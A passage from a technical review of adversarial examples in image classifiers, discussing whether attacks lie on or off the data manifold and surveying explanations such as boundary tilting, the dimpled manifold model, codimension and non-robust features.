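$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad\text{but}\quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x) \;\text{ for every other label } y'.$$

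Here $p$ is the true distribution of the data, so the original label must remain the most probable one.

They searched for such images by changing the latent code $z$ instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)), y\big), \qquad \eta = 0.3.$$

"Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization" uses the exact decoder for FONTS. For the other datasets it uses class-specific VAE-GANs, assuming that a decoder trained only on fives, for example, will generate only fives. Whether an adversarial example keeps its true label on those datasets therefore depends on the quality of the decoder.

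On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. They involved recognisable changes, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar, and usually altered the pixels more than ordinary attacks did. An unrestricted attack is unlikely to produce them because a smaller off-manifold change is enough to cause a misclassification. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, many on-manifold examples looked unrealistic because the VAE-GANs approximated the manifold poorly.

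Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, and they concluded that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation. This partly follows from the definition. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have come from the dataset and that the network misclassifies, so it is a test error found by searching instead of sampling. The relationship was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less like real test errors.

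Ordinary attacks succeeded about equally often whatever the network's test error, unless it had undergone adversarial training. The success rate could hide an improvement in robustness when it is near its ceiling, as it was at every training-set size in the supplementary experiments with fully connected networks. On CelebA, however, robustness was also measured by the average size of the perturbation, which doesn't have this ceiling, and the conclusion was the same. The result applies to a fixed architecture and training method given more data, and doesn't show how different architectures compare.

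They also trained networks on the on-manifold adversarial examples:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_i + \zeta)), y_i\big).$$

On FONTS this lowered the test error considerably, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. It returned when Stutz and colleagues dropped the VAE-GAN and trained on the most damaging shifts, shears, scalings and rotations of each image. Ordinary adversarial training raised the test error on FONTS, and a network needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the examples lying off the manifold, because the network has to learn both the task and noise patterns that never occur in real images.

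### Errors on concentric spheres

A low test error doesn't always rule out nearby errors on the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) with two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, centred on the origin of a 500-dimensional space. The classifier's task was to identify which sphere a point was on. After training on 50 million points, their network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

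They attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point after every step, which keeps the point on its sphere and preserves its true label. This attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any classifier. If it mislabels a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

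$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the dimension of the space and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The limit exists because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface is close to its equator, whichever point one chooses as the pole. Even if all the errors form one compact cap around a pole, the cap's edge comes close to most of the sphere. With $n = 500$, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million raises it only to 0.23.

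A simpler network shows how errors can be both this rare and this close. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network makes no errors if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the coefficients lay outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. A random point has a small component along every axis, so the wrong coefficients average out, but they stop doing so when an attacker moves the point toward an axis whose coefficient is wrong.

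The spheres experiment proves that a very accurate classifier can have on-manifold adversarial examples, but the geometry of the spheres is nearly the opposite of that of natural images. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so only one direction is perpendicular to it at any point. The ideal boundary is 0.15 away in that direction, hardly closer than the errors along the sphere. We therefore can't infer from this experiment which way an unrestricted attack would go from a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

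The effect also depends on the manifold having many dimensions. With a 1% error rate, the average distance to the nearest error can be about 0.7 in ten dimensions, compared with 0.10 in 500. Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors at the dimensions they tried below 100. Most estimates of dimension for natural images are also below 100, although diffusion-based estimates for MNIST reach 152. Low dimension may also be why on-manifold attacks followed the test error so closely in Stutz and colleagues' work, which used latent codes of six or ten numbers.

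### Drawings whose labels can be recomputed

Squiggles, a dataset of computer-drawn curves by Kindermans and Staats, is closer to natural images in this respect. The program draws each picture from 100 points in the plane, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a space of 3,600 pixels. The task is to classify whether each curve crosses itself. Kindermans and Staats trained a standard image network on 66 million different drawings, about 55 times the size of the ImageNet training set, and it labelled 98.75% of test drawings correctly.

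They tried latent attacks of nine sizes and recomputed the true label after each one. The most damaging size reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. Larger attacks reduced accuracy less, because they tended to change the true label as well or to make the drawing easier to classify. A pixel attack with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%.

The two attacks also produced different kinds of error. Kindermans and Staats estimated the distance from each drawing's latent code to the nearest code with the other true label. Only 6% of ordinary drawings were within 0.01875 of such a code, compared with 53% of the drawings that the network misclassified without an attack. The on-manifold adversarial errors also tended to be close to the true boundary, and people find many of them ambiguous. Kindermans and Staats call such errors excusable. The pixel attack, however,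 worked on almost any drawing, including ones with an obvious crossing.

To test whether these attacks depend on leaving the manifold, they retrained the network on drawings with random noise added to every pixel. They describe this as inflating the manifold to include the adversarial images. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were again on difficult drawings.

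This improvement is striking because Goodfellow and colleagues had found almost no benefit from training on noise on MNIST. The size of the noise relative to the attack probably explains much of the difference. Goodfellow and colleagues used noise of the same size as the attack, whereas the noise on Squiggles had a typical length of $0.08 \times \sqrt{3600} = 4.8$, or 32 times the length of the attack. Noise that large can make a network insensitive to small changes in almost any direction. The Squiggles experiment is good evidence that the original errors came from a lack of training data around the manifold, but it doesn't show that modest noise will remove them.

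A perturbation can look meaningful and still work mainly by moving the image off the manifold. Attacks on the retrained network concentrated on meaningful parts of the drawing, such as the place where a curve might cross itself. But when Kindermans and Staats split these perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, most of the effect still came from the off-manifold part.

### Low probability and purification

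Much of the early evidence for photographs concerns probability rather than distance. Song and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with four methods and gave each altered image a p-value, $(T + 1)/(N + 1)$, where $N$ is the number of training images and $T$ is the number of training images no more probable than the altered one. If the altered images came from the same distribution as the training images, every p-value would be equally likely. The p-values for clean test images were close to uniform. Those for one-step and repeated gradient attacks were far from uniform, while those for attacks designed to find small perturbations, including Carlini–Wagner, were less so.

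Song and colleagues also tried moving the images back toward higher probability. Their method, PixelDefend, goes through an image one value at a time and replaces each value with the most probable one within a small range. This raised accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 32% to 70%. An improvement this large suggests that low probability had something to do with the errors.

However, the attacks in that test ignored the purification step. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked PixelDefend and an ordinary classifier together and reduced accuracy to 9% with a budget of 0.031. They also examined a defence that projects MNIST digits onto the images a generative network can produce. Some of those images were adversarial, and even a perfect projection would leave them unchanged. Moving an image back to an estimated manifold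 removes some errors, but an attacker can aim for those that remain.

### Neighbours inside the network

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) estimates local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), the dimension of the data around an image, from the distances to the nearest clean images. The formula is almost the same as the one Pope and colleagues used for whole datasets. Ma, Li and colleagues reasoned that LID should be low for an image on the manifold, because its neighbours lie along the manifold. It should be higher for an adversarial example just off the manifold, because its neighbours should come from several classes, which together span more dimensions.

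Ma and colleagues applied the formula to both the pixels and the activations in every layer of a network, which are the numbers the layer computes from the image. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples had clearly higher values than clean images in the final layer, while random noise of the same size did not raise the values. This is an advantage over likelihood, which is lower for both adversarial and noisy images than for clean ones.

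For a Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, a detector that combined the LID values from all layers had an AUC of 98.9%, which is the probability that it ranks a random adversarial example above a random non-adversarial one. But taken one layer at a time, the values began to separate adversarial examples from the others only in the late, fully connected layers, not in the pixels, where the image manifold lies. High LID is therefore evidence that the network represents adversarial examples unusually, not that the images are far from the natural image manifold.

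It isn't even a reliable sign of that. Carlini–Wagner attacks have a confidence setting, which controls how far the wrong label's score must exceed the right label's. Ma and colleagues used low-confidence examples, but Athalye and colleagues found that high-confidence examples escaped the detector even when the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested whether training the detector on the kind of example it had to detect would restore its performance. On CIFAR-10, it caught 89% of Carlini–Wagner examples at the lowest confidence setting, but only 43% at a setting of 20. When it was trained on a mixture of confidence settings, it caught less than 45% at every setting. On MNIST, one set of examples made for a different network fooled the target network more than 98% of the time, and the detector caught only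 31% of them.

A likely reason is that, in the late layers, a low-confidence example sits between classes and has neighbours from both, while a high-confidence one is well inside the wrong class, where its neighbours look normal. Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, found a pattern that fits this. They counted how many of an adversarial example's nearest training images in each hidden layer belonged to the correct class and how many to the wrong one. In the early layers, most belonged to the correct class. For $\ell_\infty$ PGD examples, most belonged to the wrong class in later layers, and in two of the three networks almost all eventually did. Examples from attacks that minimise the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ norm often had more neighbours from the correct class even near the last hidden layer.

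Pócoš and colleagues attribute the difference to the norm, but the perturbations also differed in size. On CIFAR-10, the average PGD perturbation had an $\ell_2$ length of 1.46, compared with 0.21 for Carlini–Wagner. PGD tends to use its whole perturbation budget, so it may push images further into the wrong class under any norm. A fair test would compare adversarial examples with equal perturbation lengths or equal classifier confidence.

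They also found that adversarial examples mixed with clean test images in most layers, while noise patterns that a network confidently assigned to a class formed separate groups. This is consistent with the off-manifold results, because a perturbation can be almost perpendicular to the manifold and still be so short that the altered image remains much closer to its original than to any other image.

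### From small grey images to photographs

Serban and colleagues reasonably called the off-manifold claim unproven in 2018, since the evidence came largely from detectors that were only partly accurate. Neither detecting an adversarial image nor failing to detect it establishes whether the image lies on the manifold. The experiments on FONTS and Squiggles answered the objection for synthetic images, because they used a known manifold and needed no detector.

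It is harder to tell whether an adversarial example lies off the manifold when the images are photographs, because natural photographs already contain faint irregularities from lenses and compression. The set of natural photographs may be better pictured as a layer with some thickness than as a surface, and an adversarial example leaves that layer only if the perturbation is larger than the thickness.

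The CIFAR-10 evidence gives a rough idea of the scale. Random changes of up to eight steps per pixel value already made images improbable under Song and colleagues' model, so clean CIFAR-10 images apparently contain less noise than that. An attack that uses the full 8/255 budget should therefore end outside the layer. It is much less clear whether the Carlini–Wagner perturbations of Pócoš and colleagues do, because a length of 0.21 spread over 3,072 numbers typically changes each by about one step in 255, which is comparable to the rounding in an image file.

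It is also unclear how well the on-manifold results carry over beyond Squiggles. Squiggles has exact labels and practically unlimited data, while some ImageNet photographs show two objects and could correctly have either label. Kindermans and Staats expect that ordinary classifiers would remain vulnerable to adversarial examples even with a larger, cleaner ImageNet. In earlier experiments, training on noise worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than it did on Squiggles. Accuracy after noise training also fell from 92.8% to 88.5% when Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the Squiggles drawings and doubled the attack's length to match.

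On-manifold errors exist for photographs, since any unaltered photograph that a classifier gets wrong is one. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, call these natural adversarial samples and try to generate more with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Their method steers the generator toward images that combine features of the true class and the wrong one. During part of the denoising, it also uses an ImageNet classifier's gradient to push the image toward the wrong class. The idea is that classifiers often rely on context, so they may not recognize a shark lying on sand.

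The extra steering is necessary because classifier gradients alone tended to add little more than a faint perturbation to the picture the generator would have made without them. Collins and colleagues suggest that the generator pulls the image toward the manifold while an ordinary classifier's gradient pushes it into the nearest adversarial region just outside. If they are right, even an attack that uses a generative model to stay near natural images tends by default to make small off-manifold changes. To counter this, they averaged the classifier's outputs over several transformed copies of the image, which weakens such perturbations.

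The resulting images fooled other classifiers far more often than PGD examples did. When the gradients came from ResNet-50 and the target was a wrong class similar in meaning to the true one, the images fooled nine classifiers 68% of the time on average, compared with 18% for PGD examples. An adversarially trained ResNet mislabelled 65% of them but only 5% of the PGD examples.

Collins and colleagues judged naturalness by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two whole sets of images. A lower FID means that the sets are more alike, but it doesn't give any single image's distance to the manifold. Their results for ResNet-50 were mixed:

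| Images | FID to ordinary ImageNet photographs | FID to naturally misclassified photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs used for comparison | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| Classifier gradients alone, random wrong class | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 51.4 | 95.9 |

NatADiff's images were more like naturally misclassified photographs but less like ordinary ones when the wrong class was chosen at random, and the reverse when it was similar to the true class. Some of the images may also fail the label condition of Stutz and colleagues, because part of the steering comes from a text prompt that names both classes. A picture meant to show a burger might also contain a banana, and a classifier that labels it "banana" would not clearly be wrong.

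## Why decision boundaries pass close to the manifold

A tiny off-manifold perturbation can change the predicted label only if the decision boundary passes very close to the image. The boundary can be that close because ordinary training penalizes errors only on natural images, which leaves the boundary largely unconstrained in directions along which those images never vary. Researchers disagree about why it actually ends up there, and their explanations imply different things about what adversarial training changes.

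### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016) began *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* by objecting to Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, in which many small changes add up to a large change in the score. They pointed out that the score of the unaltered image also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the change to the original score stays the same.

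To test this, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST, once with the original 28 × 28 digits and once with digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations of length 4.6 for the original digits and 31 for the enlarged ones. Enlarging an image this much multiplies all distances by about seven, so the two perturbations were about equally visible.

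They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier, an SVM, has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The SVM ignores the left half, so to change its prediction an attacker has to turn the black half white, and a person would then change the label too.

Their own explanation starts with a direction $z$ in which the data hardly vary. Rotating the boundary's weight vector toward $z$ changes few labels, because the images have almost the same value of $z$. But it brings the boundary closer to all of them. For normally distributed data, tilting from an angle $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the label of this fraction of images:

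$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right],$$

where $v_z$ is the variance along $z$ and $v$ is the variance along the direction from which the boundary tilts. If $v_z$ is a millionth of $v$, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. It also brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical image.

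Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. The angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors is the deviation angle. They define the strength of a classifier's adversarial examples by reflecting one class's average image $i$ across the boundary to get $m(i)$, and comparing the result with the other class's average $j$:

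$$s = \arctan\left(\frac{\|j - m(i)\|}{\|i - m(i)\|}\right).$$

The strength is zero if the reflection lands exactly on the other average and approaches 90° as the boundary approaches $i$. When the boundary passes near the midpoint between the two averages, the strength approximately equals the deviation angle.

### How tilt affects the distance from the manifold

A two-dimensional example shows how the decision boundary's tilt affects the distances researchers measure. Suppose all the data lie on the horizontal axis, which serves as the manifold, and the classifier is $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 + k x_2)$. Because $x_2$ is zero for all the data, every value of $k$ gives them the same labels. The boundary is vertical when $k = 0$ and tilts toward the horizontal axis as $k$ grows.

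Consider an attack on the point $(1, 0)$. The shortest route to the boundary is perpendicular to it, so the perturbation is

$$\delta = -\frac{(1, k)}{1 + k^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}, \qquad \text{distance off the axis} = \frac{k}{1+k^2}.$$

An attack of fixed length $\epsilon$ in the same direction ends $\epsilon k/\sqrt{1+k^2}$ off the axis, whether or not it changes the label.

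| $k$ | Length of shortest attack | Its distance off the axis | Distance off the axis at fixed length $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | $0.995\epsilon$ |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | $0.71\epsilon$ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing tilt always brings fixed-length attacks closer to the manifold. For shortest attacks, the distance to the manifold first rises from 0.10 to 0.50, because the attack has to go much further, and falls only when $k$ drops below 1. Changing the rule for stopping the attack can therefore reverse a study's conclusion. Fixed-length attacks also need to be checked for success, because with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $k = 0$ the attack stays exactly on the manifold but doesn't fool the classifier.

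Kim, Seo and Jeon conjectured in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that adversarial training removes tilt along low-variance directions, which in this example would mean reducing $k$.

### Overfitting as the cause of tilt

The example does not show why training would produce a large $k$. Tanay and Griffin attribute it to overfitting. They replaced 5% of their half-black and half-white images with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an expected error rate below 2.5%. An SVM trained to allow some training errors had a deviation angle of 3% of a right angle, while one trained to fit every image reached 97% because it used chance patterns in the noise to separate the corrupted images. The second SVM's adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked meaningless, like those for deep networks.

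The same trend appeared on MNIST. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the penalty on large weights, the SVM's deviation angle rose from 5% to 92% of a right angle. Test error was lowest at intermediate penalties. With the weakest penalties, the SVM relied increasingly on components that vary little across the images.

Whitening, a common preprocessing step that rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction, produced an extreme case. It greatly magnified components in which the digits varied only through numerical error. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5%, yet perturbations of length about $10^{-18}$ could fool it.

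These demonstrations show that tilt can create adversarial examples in linear classifiers, but Tanay and Griffin only hypothesise that something similar happens in deep networks. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary attacks on their networks succeeded about equally often however many training images they used. If overfitting were the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks, more training images should have made those attacks succeed less often.

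The SVM also never tilted along directions in which the digits don't vary at all. A classifier can overfit only along directions in which the data vary at least slightly, so this account covers low-variance directions but not directions strictly perpendicular to the data.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues propose that training itself pulls the boundary toward the manifold. They picture images of two classes arranged like a chessboard on a horizontal sheet inside a box. One might expect a classifier to separate the classes with vertical walls. They argue that a network finds an easier solution in two phases:

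1. In the clinging phase, the boundary moves to the sheet. If it starts above a region of the sheet, one class there is on the wrong side and pulls the boundary down, while the other class is already on the correct side and exerts no pull. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, the pull is upward. In both cases, the boundary gets closer to the images.
2. In the dimpling phase, the boundary bends slightly below the images of one class and slightly above those of the other. A steep change in the network's output perpendicular to the sheet allows these dimples to be shallow.

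Because the decision boundary passes close to the manifold, an attacker needs only a short step perpendicular to the manifold to cross it. The perturbation doesn't resemble the target class because real images of that class lie far away along the manifold.

The first phase is a simplification. Under cross-entropy, correctly classified images also push the boundary away, though this effect weakens as the network becomes more confident. Whether the boundary stays close to the data therefore depends on how these effects balance during training.

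Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on data lying on a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The networks had 4,000 hidden units, and only the first layer was trainable. The boundary moved close to the data in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and later developed dimples. For CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and found that it dropped during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This matches the model, but the distance was already small before training, and other mechanisms that make a network more sensitive to its input would also reduce it.

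They also tested whether attacks on image classifiers are perpendicular to the manifold, using autoencoders to estimate the tangent space. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its on-manifold part, so a larger ratio means a more perpendicular perturbation. In a separate test, they restricted PGD to the tangent space and compared the perturbation length needed with that of an unrestricted attack.

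| Dataset | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio for a PGD perturbation | On-manifold attack length relative to unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations were more perpendicular than random ones. The last two columns nearly agree, as they would if the classifier were approximately linear around each image. If a fraction $s$ of such a classifier's gradient length lies in the tangent space, the shortest attack within that space is $1/s$ times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. The fact that on-manifold attacks are longer is therefore not separate evidence that the boundary clings to the manifold. A network whose gradient pointed in a random direction would show a similar difference.

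Errors in the estimated manifold further weaken the test. Shamir and colleagues calculated each tangent space at the autoencoder's reconstruction, not at the original image. For CIFAR-10, they report an average distance of 7.88 between the reconstruction and the original, although their mean squared error implies about 0.55. Both distances are larger than the typical perturbation's length of about 0.3. Even so, the on-manifold parts of the perturbations were visually meaningful, while the off-manifold parts were hard to interpret. For example, one on-manifold part began to turn an 8 into a 2 by opening its loops.

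According to Shamir and colleagues, adversarial training deepens the dimples. The training images are displaced perpendicular to the manifold but keep their original labels, so the network has to move the boundary beyond them. This lengthens the perpendicular route to the boundary but hardly changes the route along the manifold. The gradient therefore turns partly along the manifold, which would explain why attacks on these networks contain features of the target class.

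Unlike removing tilt, deepening the dimples keeps the boundary's shape roughly the same, so a somewhat longer step in the old off-manifold direction should still fool the network. The shortest attack could also end further from the manifold than before. Shamir and colleagues illustrated the deepening with two networks trained on data from a flat sheet in three dimensions, which is much simpler than photographs. They also leave open why perturbations made for one network often fool another.

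### Room for errors around the manifold

The number of directions perpendicular to the manifold may matter more than the boundary's exact shape. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) focuses on this number, called the codimension, which is the dimension of the surrounding space minus the dimension of the manifold. A classifier that resists every perturbation of length up to $\epsilon$ has to be correct throughout a tube of that radius around the manifold. This tube has as many dimensions as the whole space, even if the manifold has few.

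Adversarial training works with balls of radius $\epsilon$ around a finite set $X$ of training images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for a sufficiently narrow tube around a $k$-dimensional manifold $M$ in $d$ dimensions, these balls fill at most the fraction

$$\frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}} \cdot \frac{|X|\,\epsilon^k}{\mathrm{vol}(M)}$$

of the tube's volume, where $V_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions. The fraction tends to zero as the codimension grows.

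In one of the paper's test problems, the two classes are parallel 20 × 20 squares a distance of 2 apart. Balls of radius 1 around a grid of 450 training points cover both squares completely. For these numbers, the formula gives about $3.5/d$, so the balls fill at most 3.5% of the tube in 100 dimensions and 0.7% in 500. Training points dense enough to cover the manifold can therefore leave most of the space around it uncovered.

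Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks adversarially on this problem with a budget of 1, but still found adversarial examples within that budget. The perturbations needed became smaller as the codimension grew. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points helped but didn't eliminate the adversarial examples. Yet a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, made no errors with only 450 points. Moving an image straight off its square increases its distance to every training point on that square, but those points remain closer than the other square's points until the image is about halfway to the other square.

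High codimension therefore allows errors but does not make them inevitable. A classifier can correctly label even points outside all the training balls if it extends its labels sensibly away from the data. On MNIST, attacks designed for a nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it, but the altered digits began to look like digits of the wrong class.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of attacks on ordinarily trained networks. Their data were two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3 in spaces of different dimensions. They counted the fast-gradient-sign perturbations (taken under the $\ell_2$ norm) that came within 10° of perpendicular to the circle. The chance figures in the last column follow from the geometry of random directions.

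| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99% |

The perturbations are much closer to perpendicular than expected by chance when there are few extra dimensions, but not when there are 500. Even with few extra dimensions, the angle doesn't distinguish a step toward the other class from a step out of the plane into empty space, because the shortest route from one circle to the other is perpendicular to both. Perturbations against an ideal classifier would also be perpendicular on this dataset.

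### Weights that natural images never test

A more specific mechanism involves a network's initial weights, which are random and so point mostly off the manifold. Gradient descent changes the first layer's weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a flat subspace, training cannot change the part of the weights perpendicular to it. This part has no effect on natural data, but an attacker can exploit it.

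Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) showed that two-layer networks trained on such data are vulnerable in the perpendicular direction, as Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) recount in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. Haldar, Xing and Song object that the vulnerability would disappear if training continued indefinitely, because the weights within the subspace would keep growing and the initial weights perpendicular to it would become negligible by comparison. In practice, training stops long before that, so the initial weights can still matter.

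Haldar, Xing and Song propose a mechanism that also applies to fully trained networks. Their data consist of several $d$-dimensional clusters in a $D$-dimensional space, each with its own small random offset. Much of each offset is perpendicular to the directions that contain the main signal. Because every cluster has a label, the offsets help predict the label, and the network gives them some weight. An attacker can therefore add the offsets associated with the wrong label to an input.

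For two-layer ReLU networks (which replace negative values in the hidden layer with zero), they prove that such an attack succeeds with high probability. Its largest change to any coordinate is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d\sqrt{2\log(2g)}}{c\,g\,\tau}, \qquad g = D - d,$$

where $\tau$ is the typical size of the offset in each coordinate and $c$ measures how evenly the clusters are divided between the labels. Under their assumptions, this bound goes to zero as the dimension gap $g$ grows.

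The result is much weaker for Euclidean length, where the bound for off-manifold attacks levels off instead of going to zero, and the bound for on-manifold attacks is similar or slightly smaller. The $\ell_\infty$ result arises largely because a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length can be spread more thinly over more coordinates. All the bounds are upper limits, so they don't prove that on-manifold attacks must be larger than off-manifold ones.

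Without the offsets, a fully trained network would have no off-manifold weights apart from noise. The vulnerable directions are therefore somewhat relevant to the labels in the training data, and the mechanism resembles boundary tilt along a weakly informative direction.

Haldar and colleagues varied the dimension gap on real images by adding grey borders to MNIST digits. The borders contain no information, but their pixel values aren't zero, so training can change the weights attached to them. As the borders grew, shorter $\ell_2$ perturbations fooled the networks, until the required length levelled off. The researchers also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. The networks became more vulnerable to $\ell_\infty$ attacks as resolution increased, while the images' intrinsic dimension, estimated with one nearest-neighbour method, stayed between 21 and 23.

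They suggest that adversarial training works by closing the dimension gap, since perturbed images can spread in every direction around the originals. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's volume calculation is a reason for caution, because perturbed images can span all the dimensions and still occupy a minute fraction of the space in which the classifier needs to be correct.

### Slow learning in low-variance directions

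Removing unused dimensions with principal component analysis hasn't made networks robust, which suggests that these dimensions aren't the whole problem. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, attribute the remaining vulnerability to slow learning in low-variance directions, which they treat as the off-manifold directions.

Their example is a classifier that distinguishes birds from insects by wing length and whether the animal has a beak. Wing length varies a lot and separates most cases, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest birds, and only beaks settle those cases. The classifier quickly learns to use wing length, and may label every animal correctly long before it gives beaks enough weight. Until then, the boundary runs too close to many of the animals.

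The cause is ill-conditioning, meaning that the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction, and the step has to be small enough not to overshoot where the curvature is greatest. That is the high-variance direction, so progress in the low-variance direction is very slow. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, Haldar, Xing and colleagues prove convergence rates in which the number of steps for the low-variance weights grows with

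$$\left(\frac{\sigma_\parallel}{\sigma_\perp}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma_\parallel$ and $\sigma_\perp$ are the standard deviations in the high- and low-variance directions. A tenfold difference between them means roughly a hundredfold difference in training time. If the high-variance features already separate the classes, the slow direction doesn't matter.

The ill-conditioning account almost reverses Tanay and Griffin's. In their experiments, a classifier becomes vulnerable by relying too much on low-variance directions, whereas the classifier in the bird example is vulnerable because it relies on one too little. Both accounts can be true, since a low-variance feature may be a chance pattern in one dataset and a reliable sign of the class in another. But Tanay and Griffin's remedy is to penalise large weights more strongly, while the remedy under the ill-conditioning account is to train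 for longer.

Haldar, Xing and colleagues tested longer training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The loss on clean training images was close to zero after about ten epochs, but robust accuracy kept rising over 1,000 epochs. It rose faster with an optimiser that adapts its steps to the curvature, reaching about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST against PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of ordinary training gave about 60% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, more than the 47% they quote for an adversarially trained network. Networks with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activations during training, showed no improvement.

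It would be surprising if ordinary training made networks this robust, so PGD may have failed for another reason. When a network is so confident that its loss rounds to zero, the gradient can also round to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that several defences seemed robust only because they made gradients uninformative. An attack based on the network's raw scores, or one that uses no gradients, would be a much better test.

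Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, distinguishes between an image's distance to the decision boundary and a particular attack's ability to find a perturbation that reaches it. Huang defines the image's escape energy as the size of the smallest permitted perturbation that takes it to the boundary. For the point $(1,0)$ in the tilting example, this is $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$. The long-training results measure the success of one attack, while the theory behind them concerns the distance to the boundary. Huang's framework takes the classifier as given, so it can describe a nearby boundary but not explain why training put it there.

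### Non-robust features

The off-manifold directions may also contain information useful for classification. In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that images contain non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label even though people don't notice them and small perturbations can change them. On this view, an adversarial example exploits real patterns that the network learned from its training data.

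Shamir and colleagues describe their main experiment in a simplified form with two classes, cats and guacamole:

1. Train a network to distinguish the two classes.
2. Perturb every training image so that this network assigns it to the other class.
3. Give each perturbed image the label of that other class. A picture that still looks like a cat now has the label "guacamole".
4. Train a new network from scratch on only these images and labels.

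Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, but a network trained on it labels many ordinary test images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain real features of the classes, which the network learns and then detects in natural images.

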